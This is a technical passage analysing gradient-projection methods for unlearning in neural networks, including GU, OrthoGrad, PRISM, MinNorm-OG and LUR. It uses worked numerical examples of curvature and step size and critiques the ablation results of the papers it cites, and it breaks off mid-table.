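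Gradient clipping limits the size of a gradient. The common form multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which preserves orthogonality. Clipping each weight's gradient separately does not preserve it. For example, (1.2, −0.6) is orthogonal to (1, 2), but clipping it to (1, −0.6) breaks that orthogonality. Scaling each tensor's gradient by its own factor breaks a constraint on the whole model but not GU's constraints, because GU makes each tensor's contribution neutral on its own.

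### GU's metric

Zhou and colleagues say that GU, unlike OrthoGrad, projects in the geometry of the optimizer. Their algorithm multiplies the gradients by

W = diag(1/√(v + ε))

then projects, multiplies by the inverse of W, and passes the result to Adam. Apart from the position of ε, W is M itself and not its square root. Adam's multiplication by M therefore cancels the inverse of W, and the resulting step is orthogonal to M g_r instead of g_r.

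With the numbers above, the scaled gradients are (−1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the step is η(0.01, −0.10). The step lowers the retain loss by about 0.09η, so it is not neutral, and lowers the forget loss by only 0.01η. With g_f = (0, −1), the step instead raises the retain loss by 0.089η, compared with 0.1η without projection. These figures are calculated from the published formulas, assuming a frozen M and no momentum, retain term or sign-aware rule. GU's released code may scale the gradients differently.

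The paper is inconsistent about the metric. Its ablation appendix gives diag(v^(−1/2)), which corresponds to scaling by √M and would make the step neutral.

GU's theorems do not establish which scaling is right. They use an inner product uᵀSv, where the matrix S defines the metric. As Zhou and colleagues note in a remark after one proof, this inner product gives the true change in a loss only if one replaces each ordinary gradient g with the *metric gradient* S⁻¹g. The metric gradient matches Adam's step only if S⁻¹ = M, but the algorithm sets S = WᵀW = M² and projects ordinary gradients.

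Another remark, that ordinary and metric gradients have the same orthogonal directions under S, is false in general. With S = M² in the example, the directions orthogonal to g_r under S are multiples of (0.01, −1), while those orthogonal to S⁻¹g_r are multiples of (1, −1). Only steps along (1, −1) leave the retain loss unchanged.

GU also stores its basis vectors in scaled coordinates. As v changes, the stored vectors no longer match the current scaling, and the published procedure does not rescale them.

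### What the ablations show

Zhou and colleagues compared Adam's geometry with ordinary (Euclidean) geometry, and AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using SimNPO as the forgetting method. The scores are extraction strengths on TOFU.

| Model and setting | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, GU, ordinary geometry | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 1B, GU, Adam geometry | 0.21 | 0.65 |
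| 3B, SimNPO alone, AdamW | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 3B, GU, ordinary geometry | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 3B, GU, Adam geometry | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 3B, SimNPO alone, SGD | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 3B, GU, SGD | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Adam's geometry did slightly better than ordinary geometry on both models. On the three-billion-parameter model, ordinary geometry accounted for 0.18 of the 0.22 improvement in forgetting. The remaining 0.04 is larger than the spread of about 0.01 that the paper reports across random seeds. The result on the smaller model is less certain, because the paper's main results list 0.12 for what appears to be the same configuration that scores 0.21 in the ablation. That gap is larger than the one between the two geometries.

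GU improved forgetting by 0.22 under both optimizers. SGD should be the cleanest test, because ordinary projection is exactly neutral under SGD without momentum or weight decay. However, according to the paper, GU keeps its own average of squared gradients when the optimizer has none. If the SGD runs used that average for scaling, their steps were not neutral either. The table is labelled as the 5% task, but its AdamW scores match the main results for the 1% task.

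Neither ablation measured g_r · d. A direct test would take one very small step from the same model under each geometry, and one without projection, then compare the changes in retain loss on the protected batch. Without that test, the scores show that GU helped in these runs, but not that neutrality was the reason.

### Projection with natural gradients

Natural gradient descent uses a different preconditioner, the inverse of the *Fisher matrix* F, which measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to its parameters. For a small step d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½ dᵀFd. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ therefore makes the step smaller along directions that change the outputs most.

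*ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) combines this with orthogonal gradient descent (OGD). It multiplies both the new gradient and the stored gradients from old tasks by an approximate F⁻¹, then removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the stored ones. The step is therefore orthogonal to F⁻¹g_old rather than to g_old. GU's published formulas have the same mismatch, with M in place of F⁻¹.

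They trained a small network on 15 digit-image tasks in sequence and compared ONG with ordinary OGD.

| Tasks | Method | Average accuracy | Average forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels | OGD | 82.7% | 4.2 |
| Shuffled pixels | ONG | 32.5% | 58.7 |
| Rotated digits | OGD | 77.7% | 16.1 |
| Rotated digits | ONG | 69.1% | 28.7 |

ONG reached 96.4% accuracy on the last shuffled task, against 93.4% for OGD, but its accuracy on the first task fell to 5.4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the projection has to suit the geometry of the natural gradient. The algebra supports this conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They report results for only one learning rate, and multiplying by F⁻¹ can make steps much longer, which would also increase forgetting. They also didn't test the natural gradient without projection.

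Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) tested that control, ONG, in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, and it did poorly on most of their five benchmarks. Their method, FOPNG, uses the Fisher metric both to project the gradient and to fix the length of each step. It beat OGD on four benchmarks and did poorly on the fifth, shuffled digits, and it took 40% to 80% longer than OGD and elastic weight consolidation. They attribute ONG's poor results to projecting before preconditioning, but ONG's algorithm preconditions first.

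FOPNG isn't neutral in the sense used here either. It aims for g_old · F_old d = 0, where F_old is the Fisher matrix on old data, rather than g_old · d = 0. In the two-weight example, with both Fisher matrices equal to M⁻¹, its formula raises the old loss by 0.82η before the final rescaling. The formula also lacks a factor of F_new⁻¹, the inverse Fisher matrix on new data, so it doesn't generally meet even its own condition. Garg and colleagues found that estimating the Fisher matrix from a single random example still gave reasonable average accuracy, so FOPNG's good results probably don't depend on an accurate estimate. The fixed step length may explain part of these results, because it limits how much each update can change the model's outputs on new data.

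A preconditioner can also protect retained knowledge without projection. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) uses the Hessian of the retain loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, to make the forgetting update smaller in directions where that loss curves steeply. Computing this matrix is infeasible for large models, so the method approximates its effect by alternating fast and slow parameter updates. The method made an image generator forget one CIFAR-10 class in 50 steps, while earlier methods took thousands.

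## Curvature: what one projected step still does to the retain loss

Even a step that is exactly orthogonal to the retain gradient can raise the retain loss, because the gradient changes along the way. The Hessian H of the retain loss records this change, and including it gives a better estimate than the linear one:

change in L_r ≈ g_r · d + ½ dᵀHd

The quantity dᵀHd is the curvature along the step times the step's squared length. Doubling the step size η doubles the linear term and quadruples the quadratic term.

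Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, derive what is left after projection against a single retain gradient. The linear term vanishes, and the retain loss changes by

½ η² u⊥ᵀHu⊥

plus terms that shrink faster than η². Their main text says that, in a linearized sense, the retain loss does not increase locally. But by their own derivation it does increase wherever it curves upward along the step, and near a minimum it curves upward or is flat in every direction.

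### A loss with one stiff direction

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and the retain loss

L_r = ½ (100x² + y²)

The retain loss is 100 times more sharply curved along x than along y, so x is a *stiff* direction. At the point (0, 1), the retain gradient is (0, 1). Suppose the forgetting direction is u = (1, 1). Projection removes its second coordinate and leaves (1, 0), which is the stiff direction. The retain loss then rises as follows.

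| Step | η = 0.1 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprojected, η(1, 1) | 0.605 | 0.00105 |
| Projected, η(1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Projected, rescaled to the original length | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

Projection removes 95% of the damage at the small step size but only 17% at the large one, where rescaling the projected step causes more damage than using no projection.

For the unprojected step, the linear term is η and the quadratic term is ½ × 101 × η² = 50.5η². The two are equal at η = 1/50.5, or about 0.02. In general, they are equal at

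η* = 2 (g_r · u) / (uᵀHu)

Most of the damage is linear when the learning rate is well below η*, and projection can prevent that part, but at rates well above η* most of it comes from curvature, which projection does not take into account. The method therefore works only if the learning rate is small enough, though a smaller rate also requires more steps, whose effects can accumulate.

Projection compares less favourably when both steps achieve equal forgetting. The unprojected step lowers the forget loss by about 2η and the projected step by only η, so the projected step has to be twice as long to match it. The longer step raises the retain loss by 200η², which is less than the increase from the unprojected step only when η is below about 0.0067. At η = 0.1, the matched step raises the retain loss by 2.0, compared with 0.605 without projection.

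Projection can even increase the quadratic term. If the Hessian also had off-diagonal entries of −9, the unprojected quadratic term would be 41.5η², because moving y would offset part of the increase from moving x. Projection would remove the movement in y and raise the term to 50η².

### Why a worst-case bound says little

Zhou and colleagues bound the curvature term for GU in their Corollary 3.4. They assume a constant Λ such that the retain gradient never changes by more than Λ times the distance moved. With ordinary distances and a quadratic loss, Λ is the largest curvature in any direction. For a projected step of size ρ with no repair term, the bound is

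change in L_r ≤ ½ Λ ρ² ‖g_⊥‖²

The bound confirms that the damage shrinks with the square of the step size, but it uses the curvature in the stiffest direction, whatever direction the step takes. In the example, Λ = 100, and the bound for the projected step at ρ = 0.1 is 0.5, which equals the true damage because the step happens to follow the stiff direction. At the point (0.01, 0), the retain gradient is (1, 0), so projection leaves a step along y. The true damage is 0.005, while the bound is still 0.5.

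In a large model the gap can be much wider. Suppose a model has a million parameters, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in all others. The curvature along a random direction averages 0.001, so the bound overstates the average damage from a random step by a factor of 100,000. A forgetting update may do more damage than a random step, because the forget set resembles the retained data and passes through the same weights, so its gradient may lie largely in the high-curvature directions. Instead of relying on the worst case or the random average, an experimenter can compute uᵀHu for a particular update. This requires only the product of the Hessian with one vector, not the whole matrix.

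With a repair term of weight β, the corollary also guarantees an actual decrease in the retain loss if

ρ < 2β‖g_r‖² / [Λ(‖g_⊥‖² + β²‖g_r‖²)]

At (0, 1) with β = 1, this allows step sizes below 0.01, while the true limit is about 0.02. The allowed step size shrinks with the square of the retain gradient's length, so the guarantee becomes useless as that gradient approaches zero. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues leave the overall step size to the optimizer's learning rate, without estimating Λ or searching for a safe step size. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* has its own version of the bound.

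### Projection and smoothing in PRISM

Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines projection with a technique for flattening a loss. It first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It computes the forget gradient there, returns to the original weights, and projects that gradient against the gradient of one retain batch. It then adds the retain gradient and takes the step. To first order, the temporary move adds a penalty of ρ times the length of the forget gradient, which favours weights around which the forget loss is flat. This is meant to make it harder for an attacker to restore the forgotten knowledge with a little retraining.

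This smoothing acts on the forget loss and does not directly reduce the curvature of the retain loss. The term ½ dᵀHd stays as large as before unless the two losses share high-curvature directions.

An ablation on the books task of MUSE shows that the projection helped anyway. All the versions below scored zero on both memorization measures for the forget set. The table gives their scores on questions about retained knowledge before any retraining on forget data, and after 50 and 100 steps of it.

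| Version | After unlearning | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 63.2 |
| Without projection | 32.6 | 1.3 | 58.4 |
| Without smoothing the forget loss | 45.6 | 13.5 | 60.5 |
| Without the probe | 36.5 | 24.4 | 62.5 |

The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, and PRISM trains the model until the probe classifies forget examples as harmless. Removing the probe reduced retained knowledge almost as much as removing the projection did. The projected version scored 17 points higher on retained knowledge than the unprojected one, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where the linear term may well have caused a large part of the damage. The experiment did not measure the linear term or the curvature term, and it used AdamW, which does not preserve orthogonality. The recovery from 1.3 to 58.4 suggests that much of the retained knowledge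 was still in the weights and unlearning had mainly disrupted the model's ability to express it.

### When the retain gradient vanishes

Unlearning usually starts from a model whose average retain gradient is close to zero. In the example, this model is at the point (0, 0). No direction from there changes the retain loss to first order, so projection removes nothing. The step 0.1 × (1, 1) still raises the retain loss by 0.505, entirely because of curvature.

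In practice, a batch of retained examples still gives a small gradient, but much of it is sampling noise, and that noise determines what projection removes. In a model with a billion parameters, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.00003 with the forgetting update, so projection would change almost nothing. Real batch noise has more structure because it is a mixture of the individual examples' gradients, so projection may protect some retained knowledge by accident.

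In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) study the extreme case, in which a model has enough parameters to fit all its training data exactly (*interpolate* them). If the loss on each example is lowest at an exact fit, a model that interpolates the data has zero loss gradient on every example, including those in the forget set. They prove that an update built from the average loss gradients on the retain and forget sets, whatever matrices rescale them, then does not change the model, apart from any random noise the method adds.

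The theorem covers updates computed at the exact fit, which real training rarely reaches. With the usual classification loss, an exact fit would require infinitely large logits. Gradient ascent also amplifies any small remaining error, because each step away from the fit makes the next gradient larger. In one of the paper's experiments, described below, gradient ascent moved the model's outputs away from the correct values by about 1,700. With a nearly perfect fit, forgetting can therefore begin while the retain gradient is still too small to show what needs protection.

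### GU's anchor to the original model

At the first step, GU's projection has no retain-aligned part to remove, because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model starts with a zero gradient. Zhou and colleagues count this "zero-gradient baseline" as an advantage. That is true for the repair term, since a model that has not drifted needs no repair, but the guarantee in Corollary 3.4 does not cover any positive step size at this point.

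After a small displacement D from the original weights, the anchor's gradient is about FD, where the Fisher matrix F is the divergence's Hessian. Multiplying by F magnifies the stiff components of D, so the gradient shows which directions are stiff only after the model has moved along them. Suppose F has curvatures of 100 and 1, as in the example, and the update is u = (1, 1) with η = 0.01. The first step raises the divergence from 0 to 0.00505, and its gradient becomes (1, 0.01). A second unprojected step would add 0.01515, three times as much, because it starts where the divergence is already rising. Projecting the update against (1, 0.01) removes nearly all the movement along x, the stiff direction, so the second step adds only 0.00005.

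This works well here because the model has only one stiff direction. When there are several, FD is a single mixture of them. Suppose the curvatures are 100, 100 and 1, and the first step goes along (1, 1, 1). The anchor's gradient then points along (100, 100, 1). A later forget batch with the update (1, −1, 1) is almost orthogonal to that gradient, so projection barely changes the update, even though it moves both stiff parameters. GU's stored basis can cover more of these directions over time, but each anchor gradient only reflects damage that has already occurred.

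GU's published rule for adding vectors to its basis also has a weakness at the start of a run, because it ignores the gradient's size. The basis is empty at that point, so the rule accepts the first anchor gradient even if it consists of rounding error. With a limit of one vector per tensor, that vector would then fill the only slot for the whole run.

### How output gradients determine curvature

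Output gradients, which OGD protects, need not vanish when the loss gradients do. To see how they determine the curvature, take a model with one output f_i on each retained example, a target y_i, and the squared loss

L_r = ½ Σ (f_i − y_i)²

Differentiating once gives

g_r = Σ (f_i − y_i) ∇f_i

and differentiating again gives

H = Σ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + Σ (f_i − y_i) ∇²f_i

where ∇²f_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. At an exact fit, every error f_i − y_i is zero. The gradient and the second sum vanish, but the first sum remains, and it gives

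dᵀHd = Σ (∇f_i · d)²

A step orthogonal to every retained output gradient therefore leaves the retain loss unchanged to second order. The formula also implies that, with n retained examples, the Hessian has at most n independent directions of nonzero curvature, all in the span of the output gradients.

The loss ½ (100x² + y²) has this form: it is the squared loss on two retained examples with outputs 10x and y and targets of zero. At (0, 1) the model fits the first example exactly and misses the second by 1, so the loss gradient (0, 1) comes entirely from the second. Loss-gradient projection therefore protects the example the model gets wrong and leaves a step along the output gradient of the one it gets right, (10, 0). Protecting (10, 0) instead would leave the step 0.1 × (0, 1), which gives the same forgetting to first order but raises the retain loss by 0.105 rather than 0.5. Protecting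 both output gradients would leave no direction to move in.

If the model has a single output, per-example loss gradients would protect the same directions as output gradients, as long as no error is exactly zero. But in low-precision arithmetic, a tiny error can leave a loss gradient that is mostly rounding noise.

### Why one loss gradient per example is too few

With many classes, a single loss gradient no longer protects against the second-order term. Suppose a step changes the logit of class j by s_j, and the model gives that class the probability a_j. For the usual classification loss, with the correct class y and leaving aside the curvature of the logits themselves, the loss changes by about

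(Σ a_j s_j − s_y) + ½ Var(s)

where Var(s) is the variance of the logit changes when each class counts in proportion to its probability. Orthogonality to the loss gradient makes the part in brackets zero. It requires the average change to equal the change in the correct class's logit, but the other logits can still move in different directions around that average.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 80% and two wrong classes 10% each. A step that leaves the correct class's logit unchanged, raises one wrong class's logit by 2 and lowers the other's by 2 is orthogonal to the loss gradient. The variance term gives a rise of 0.4 in the loss, and the true rise is 0.44. The probability of the correct class falls to 52%, and that of the wrong class with the raised logit rises from 10% to 48%.

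This cannot happen with two classes, because the constraint forces both logits to change by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With K classes, a step has to preserve K − 1 differences between logits to keep the probabilities fixed. A 20-token answer from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million such differences, and the answer's loss gradient constrains only one combination of them. Most tokens in the vocabulary have negligible probability and contribute little to the variance, so far fewer directions matter in practice, but still more than one per answer. A method could look for the important directions by sampling alternative tokens from the model's own predictions and protecting the gradients of their log-probabilities, whose average outer product is the Fisher matrix.

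When a model is very confident, even the second-order estimate fails for large steps. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9%. Reducing the difference between the two logits by 6.9 lowers this probability to 50% and raises the loss by 0.69, but the second-order estimate predicts an increase of only 0.03. A large step can therefore be unsafe even when the loss gradient and curvature are both small. Preserving the logits would prevent this damage.

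### MinNorm-OG

Block and colleagues base their method, MinNorm-OG (minimum norm with orthogonal gradients), on output gradients. They aim for the simplest model that fits the retained data exactly, measuring simplicity by, for instance, the length of the weight vector. They note that a low retain loss can't define successful unlearning, because the original model already has one.

The method alternates between two updates:

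1. Compute the output gradients of a sample of retained examples, and split the weights θ into a part inside their span and a part θ_⊥ perpendicular to it. Shrink the perpendicular part by adding −θ_⊥ / (1 + λ), where a larger λ ≥ 0 means a smaller change.
2. Take an ordinary training step on the retained data, to repair any loss of fit.

The shrinking step is weight decay applied only outside the protected directions. The published algorithm does not take the forget set as input, so the step uses no forget gradient. In the two-input layer used earlier, the weights were (1, 1) and the retained input was (0, 2). For a linear layer the output gradient is the input, so with λ = 0 the method sets the first weight to zero and reaches (0, 1) in one step. Retraining from zero would give the same weights, and Block and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general.

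A method that does not use the forget set cannot target specific knowledge for removal. It shrinks whatever the retained data do not protect, which is right if the retain set contains everything the model should know. If the retain set is only a small sample of a language model's knowledge, the method would also weaken the knowledge missing from that sample.

MinNorm-OG minimizes the norm of the resulting weights, with a penalty on the norm of the update. Zhou and colleagues describe it as choosing updates of approximately minimum norm, but the smallest update that satisfies the constraint is no update at all.

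### Where the linear approximation of the output fails

Output gradients change along a step too. Block and colleagues give an example with a two-layer linear network that must keep an output of 1 on one retained input. One hidden unit does not respond to that input, and its outgoing weight is zero. Changing only the unit's incoming weight, or only its outgoing weight, has no effect on the output, so both slopes are zero and the constraint allows both changes. But if the step makes the unit respond with strength t and changes its outgoing weight to −t, the output becomes

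1 − t²

The squared loss, with its factor of ½, rises by ½t⁴. This agrees with the derivation above, since the loss has no first- or second-order term. A step of t = 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.00005, but a step of t = 1 raises it by 0.5 and reduces the retained output to zero.

Block and colleagues therefore add a penalty that limits the size or direction of the update. For deep linear networks, they prove that the constrained problem gives an exact solution if only the first layer may change. For a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, they allow only the last layer to change and prove that the result still fits the retained data. Both restrictions work because, with the other layers frozen, the output is linear in the weights that change, so the constraint holds at any step size. For the last layer, the output gradient is the layer's input, so the method is the same as protecting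 layer inputs.

The version in their experiments lets all the layers change and only penalizes the length of the update, so these proofs do not cover it. For classifiers, it also protects only the logit of the predicted class. The other logits can still change, so even the linear term of the retain loss may not be zero if the classifier is not fully confident.

### What the experiments found

In the experiment closest to the theory, Block and colleagues trained a small network with a single output on 50 points from a sine wave and five false points at a height of 1.5, then tried to remove the influence of the false points. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the sine wave, and reported the median over 20 trials.

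| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the false points | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Training on the retained points | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same, with noise added to the gradients | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| NegGrad+ (ascent and retain training) | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Ridge (retain training and a penalty on all weights) | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

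Ridge is the most useful comparison because it also favours small weights but protects no directions. MinNorm-OG had a clearly smaller error than Ridge at every run length, which suggests that protecting directions helped. But the two methods also differ in how strongly and how often they shrink the weights, so the table does not isolate the effect of projection. In the 1,000-epoch runs, MinNorm-OG applied its shrinking step in only five epochs and otherwise trained normally on the retained points.

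The remaining error of 0.84 is large for a wave that reaches a height of only 1. Some of it may come from gaps between the 50 points, but without the error of a retrained network it is hard to say how much. Results after ten epochs also varied widely: the middle half of the MinNorm-OG trials ranged from 1.10 to 6.02.

Another experiment used images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. In the retain set every 0 was green and every 1 was red, and in the forget set the colours were swapped. A network trained on both sets has to recognise shapes, while one retrained on the retain set alone learns to use colour, which is easier. Block and colleagues therefore tested whether the unlearned network classified images by colour. With 1% of the retain set and five epochs, median accuracy on this test was 100% for MinNorm-OG, 90% for NegGrad+, 73% for Ridge and 50% (chance level) for gradient ascent. SCRUB,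 which alternates between changing the outputs on forget data and preserving them on retained data, reached 80%. After ten epochs NegGrad+ and SCRUB also reached 100%, so MinNorm-OG's advantage was mainly speed. These are the best results from a search over settings, with five trials each.

To succeed in this test, a model must lose the ability to recognise digit shapes, because it can classify the retained data without that ability. This matches the chosen definition of unlearning, but it is close to what most developers would call collateral damage.

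In a larger test, networks learned to identify both the content and the colour of images, and the retain set contained only gray images. A retrained network would label every image gray. MinNorm-OG gave the best combinations of accuracy on gray images and forgetting of the other colours, for both handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. All the methods lost considerable accuracy on the photographs, where they could use at most 1% of the retain set and MinNorm-OG protected 20 examples at a time.

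Block and colleagues did not test language models or measure the curvature along their updates. A direct test of the second-order argument would start from a well-fitted model and compare steps of equal length, some orthogonal to loss gradients and others to output gradients. If the argument holds, the retain loss should rise roughly with the square of the step size when steps are orthogonal to loss gradients. It should rise much more slowly when they are orthogonal to output gradients, as long as the steps are short and the protected outputs cover the measured examples.

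## Long runs, outdated directions and curvature-aware constraints

Unlearning usually takes many steps, and curvature damage accumulates across them. The total depends on whether the method updates its protected directions as it runs.

Divide a path of total length ℓ into steps of length s, which makes ℓ/s steps. If the method recomputes the exact retain gradient before every step and projects against it, only the curvature term remains. One step then raises the retain loss by at most ½Λs², where Λ is the largest curvature, and the whole path raises it by at most

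(ℓ/s) × ½Λs² = ½Λℓs

Halving the step length doubles the number of steps but halves this bound.

A method that computes the retain gradient g_r only once, at the start, gets no such benefit. After the model has moved by D, the true retain gradient is about g_r + HD, where H is the Hessian of the retain loss. It has turned away from the direction that the method protects. Every step is orthogonal to the old g_r, so their sum D is too, and the total change in the retain loss is about

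½ DᵀHD

This depends on where the model ends up, not on how many steps it took. If a method refreshes its directions every k steps, the bound is ½Λℓks, the same as if each step were k times longer.

Suppose the retain loss is again L_r = ½(100x² + y²), the model starts at (0, 1), and forgetting means increasing x, so u = (1, 0). The retain gradient at the start is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to u. If the method keeps using this gradient for the projection, the model moves straight along x, and at x = 0.08 the retain loss has risen by ½ × 100 × 0.08² = 0.32. If the method recomputes the gradient at each step, the path bends. After one step of 0.01 the gradient is (1, 1), so the next step lowers y by as much as it raises x.

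| Step length | Rise in retain loss at x = 0.08, gradient fixed at the start | Rise with the gradient recomputed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.00015 |

The bent path is about five times as long, because y must fall from 1 to 0.6 to compensate for the rise in x. If the two terms of L_r are the losses on two retained examples, the first loss still rises by 0.32 along this path and the second falls by almost the same amount.

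Smaller steps also don't correct errors in the protected directions. If the retain gradient has a part e outside the protected span, the errors can add up to ‖e‖ℓ over a path of length ℓ, however short the steps are.

OrthoGrad's directions are always current, although they cover only one retain batch. GU's become outdated as the model moves once its basis is full.

### The exception for very wide networks

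In very wide networks, the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights barely change during training. Researchers describe this with the *neural tangent kernel*, a table of the inner products between the output gradients of different examples. If the gradients are constant, the outputs are a linear function of the weights, and a step orthogonal to the original output gradients of the retained examples leaves their outputs unchanged, however large the step is.

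Bennani and colleagues proved their guarantee for orthogonal gradient descent in this setting, along with a bound on how well the trained model generalises. They also studied where the setting does not hold in practice, and they stress that changes in the kernel matter for the method.

The exception applies to output gradients but not to the gradient of the average loss, which changes direction even in a linear model. In the example, the two retained outputs, 10x and y, have constant gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). The loss gradient weights these by the current errors, so one step of 0.01 still changed it from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

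### The surface of constant retain losses

Shamsian and colleagues derived OrthoGrad from the set of parameter values at which every retained example keeps its original loss. With d parameters and N_r retained examples, this set is a smooth surface of dimension d − N_r if the loss is continuously differentiable and the retained examples' loss gradients are linearly independent everywhere on the surface, meaning that none is zero or a linear combination of the others.

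To follow this surface exactly, a method would need to compute the gradients of the whole retain set at every step and correct for the surface's curvature, either by moving along a curved path or by returning to the surface after each straight step. Shamsian and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding. OrthoGrad projects against one batch and takes a straight step without returning to the surface. Its training on retain data can lower the losses again, but this reduces the average loss rather than restoring each example's original loss.

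The full-rank condition fails when the model fits a retained example perfectly, because that example's loss gradient is then zero. In the two-parameter model, the losses on the two retained examples are 50x² and ½y². At (0, 1) their gradients are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the gradient matrix has rank one and projection still allows movement along x. But both losses keep their values only at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so any small move from (0, 1) changes at least one of them.

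An almost perfect fit may satisfy the condition and still cause trouble. If v is a direction of length one along the surface of a constant loss, the surface bends in that direction with a radius of about

‖g_r‖ / vᵀHv

For the total loss at (0, 1), this radius is 1/100 = 0.01. A straight step stays close to the surface only if it is much shorter than the radius, which shrinks as the retain gradient does. A well-trained model has a small retain gradient, so unlearning therefore has to start with very small steps.

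### How far a neutral path can go

Recomputing the gradient and taking tiny steps keeps the total retain loss nearly constant, but it also limits how far the model can go. From (0, 1), the constant-loss curve is

100x² + y² = 1

and x never exceeds 0.1 on it. At (0.1, 0) the retain gradient is (10, 0), parallel to the forgetting direction, so projection leaves nothing and forgetting stops.

Suppose the model forgets the target only once x reaches 0.5. The retain loss there is at least ½ × 100 × 0.5² = 12.5, compared with 0.5 at the start. No choice of path, step size or projection rule can avoid this, because the loss depends only on the final parameters. Protecting the original gradient throughout would let the model reach the goal at (0.5, 1), with a retain loss of 13.0. The outdated constraint allows this only because the original gradient no longer shows how the retain loss changes as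 the model moves.

So when a projected run stops making progress, a better estimate of the retain gradient may not help. The developer may have to accept some damage to retained knowledge or a weaker forgetting goal. A large network has many more free directions than this model and may be able to move much farther before it reaches its limit, but the number of free directions alone doesn't determine how far the network can move along them.

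### Scaling down the stiff directions

Projection either removes a direction or leaves it unchanged. Another approach shortens the step along each direction in proportion to how sharply the retained loss curves there, which works even where the retain gradient is zero.

Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, combine this with a penalty on weight changes. Their method summarises what the network learned from earlier tasks as a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with mean μ and *precision* matrix P. The precision is high along directions that the earlier tasks determine tightly. A penalty of the form

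½ (θ − μ)ᵀP(θ − μ)

favours final weights that work for all the tasks. The method also uses P to reshape the gradient on the way there, multiplying it by P⁻¹ so that the model moves little along the tightly determined directions. The penalty alone could still let the network pass through weights that ruin the old tasks before it converges. Kao and colleagues report that the combination outperformed both standard weight penalties and projection methods, in feedforward and in recurrent networks.

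For unlearning, the corresponding matrix is the Hessian of the retain loss, H. If the two-parameter model starts at its minimum, (0, 0), with u = (1, 1), the plain step (0.05, 0.05) achieves a forget gain of 0.1 in the linear estimate and raises the retain loss by 0.126. A step along H⁻¹u, about (0.001, 0.099), achieves the same estimated gain but raises the retain loss by only 0.005.

H⁻¹u gives the smallest second-order damage for a given forget gain, but it doesn't reduce the damage caused by moving a given distance in a particular direction. If forgetting requires movement along x alone, then u = (1, 0) and H⁻¹u = (0.01, 0). This step is shorter than u but points the same way, so the limit at x = 0.1 remains.

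A simplified calculation shows why the alternating updates in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* can have a similar effect without inverting the Hessian. Take a forgetting step ηu from a minimum of the retain loss, then k ordinary training steps on the retain data with learning rate γ. The remaining displacement is about

(I − γH)ᵏ ηu

With γ = 0.005 and k = 10, retain training multiplies the movement along x by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the movement along y by 0.95. It quickly reverses movement in stiff directions and hardly affects the others. It can only reverse movement in directions that are stiff on the retain sample, so the method still depends on good retain data.

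### LUR: looking ahead along the retain gradient

A look-ahead step gives a similar correction without a separate round of repair. Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, call their method LUR. It computes the weights the model would have after one retain-training step of size α,

θ′ = θ − α g_r

and then minimises L_r(θ) + L_f(θ′), the retain loss at the current weights plus the forget loss at the look-ahead weights. By a first-order expansion,

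L_f(θ′) ≈ L_f(θ) − α g_f · g_r

so lowering this objective also favours weights where the forget and retain gradients have a large inner product. If the inner product is positive, a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. LUR therefore seeks agreement between the gradients, where projection imposes orthogonality on the step. In the classification experiments the forget loss is the negated training loss, so agreement means that the coupling is negative.

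A positive inner product is an imperfect target because it also grows when the gradients get longer. It could increase because the model fits the retain data worse, which lengthens g_r. The retain loss in the objective discourages this.

The chain rule suggests another way to understand LUR. The exact gradient of the look-ahead term is

(I − αH_r) g_f(θ′)

where H_r is the Hessian of the retain loss. This has the same form as one step of retain training after a forgetting step. In the two-parameter model, α = 0.005 halves the forget gradient along x and leaves it almost unchanged along y. At α = 0.01 the movement along x disappears, and at α = 0.03 it reverses and doubles. Patel and Qiu found the best results at α = 0.01, instability at much larger values, and behaviour like an ordinary sum of losses at very small ones. This pattern fits the formula, though they did not measure the curvature.

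The LUR experiments used image classifiers that had to forget a random 10% or 50% of their training images. The table gives the average gap from a retrained model, in percentage points, over four measures: error on the forgotten images, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on test images, and the result of a test for whether the forgotten images were in the training data. Scissor Hands is an earlier method that explicitly projects conflicting gradients, and SalUn updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

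| Method | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 10% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
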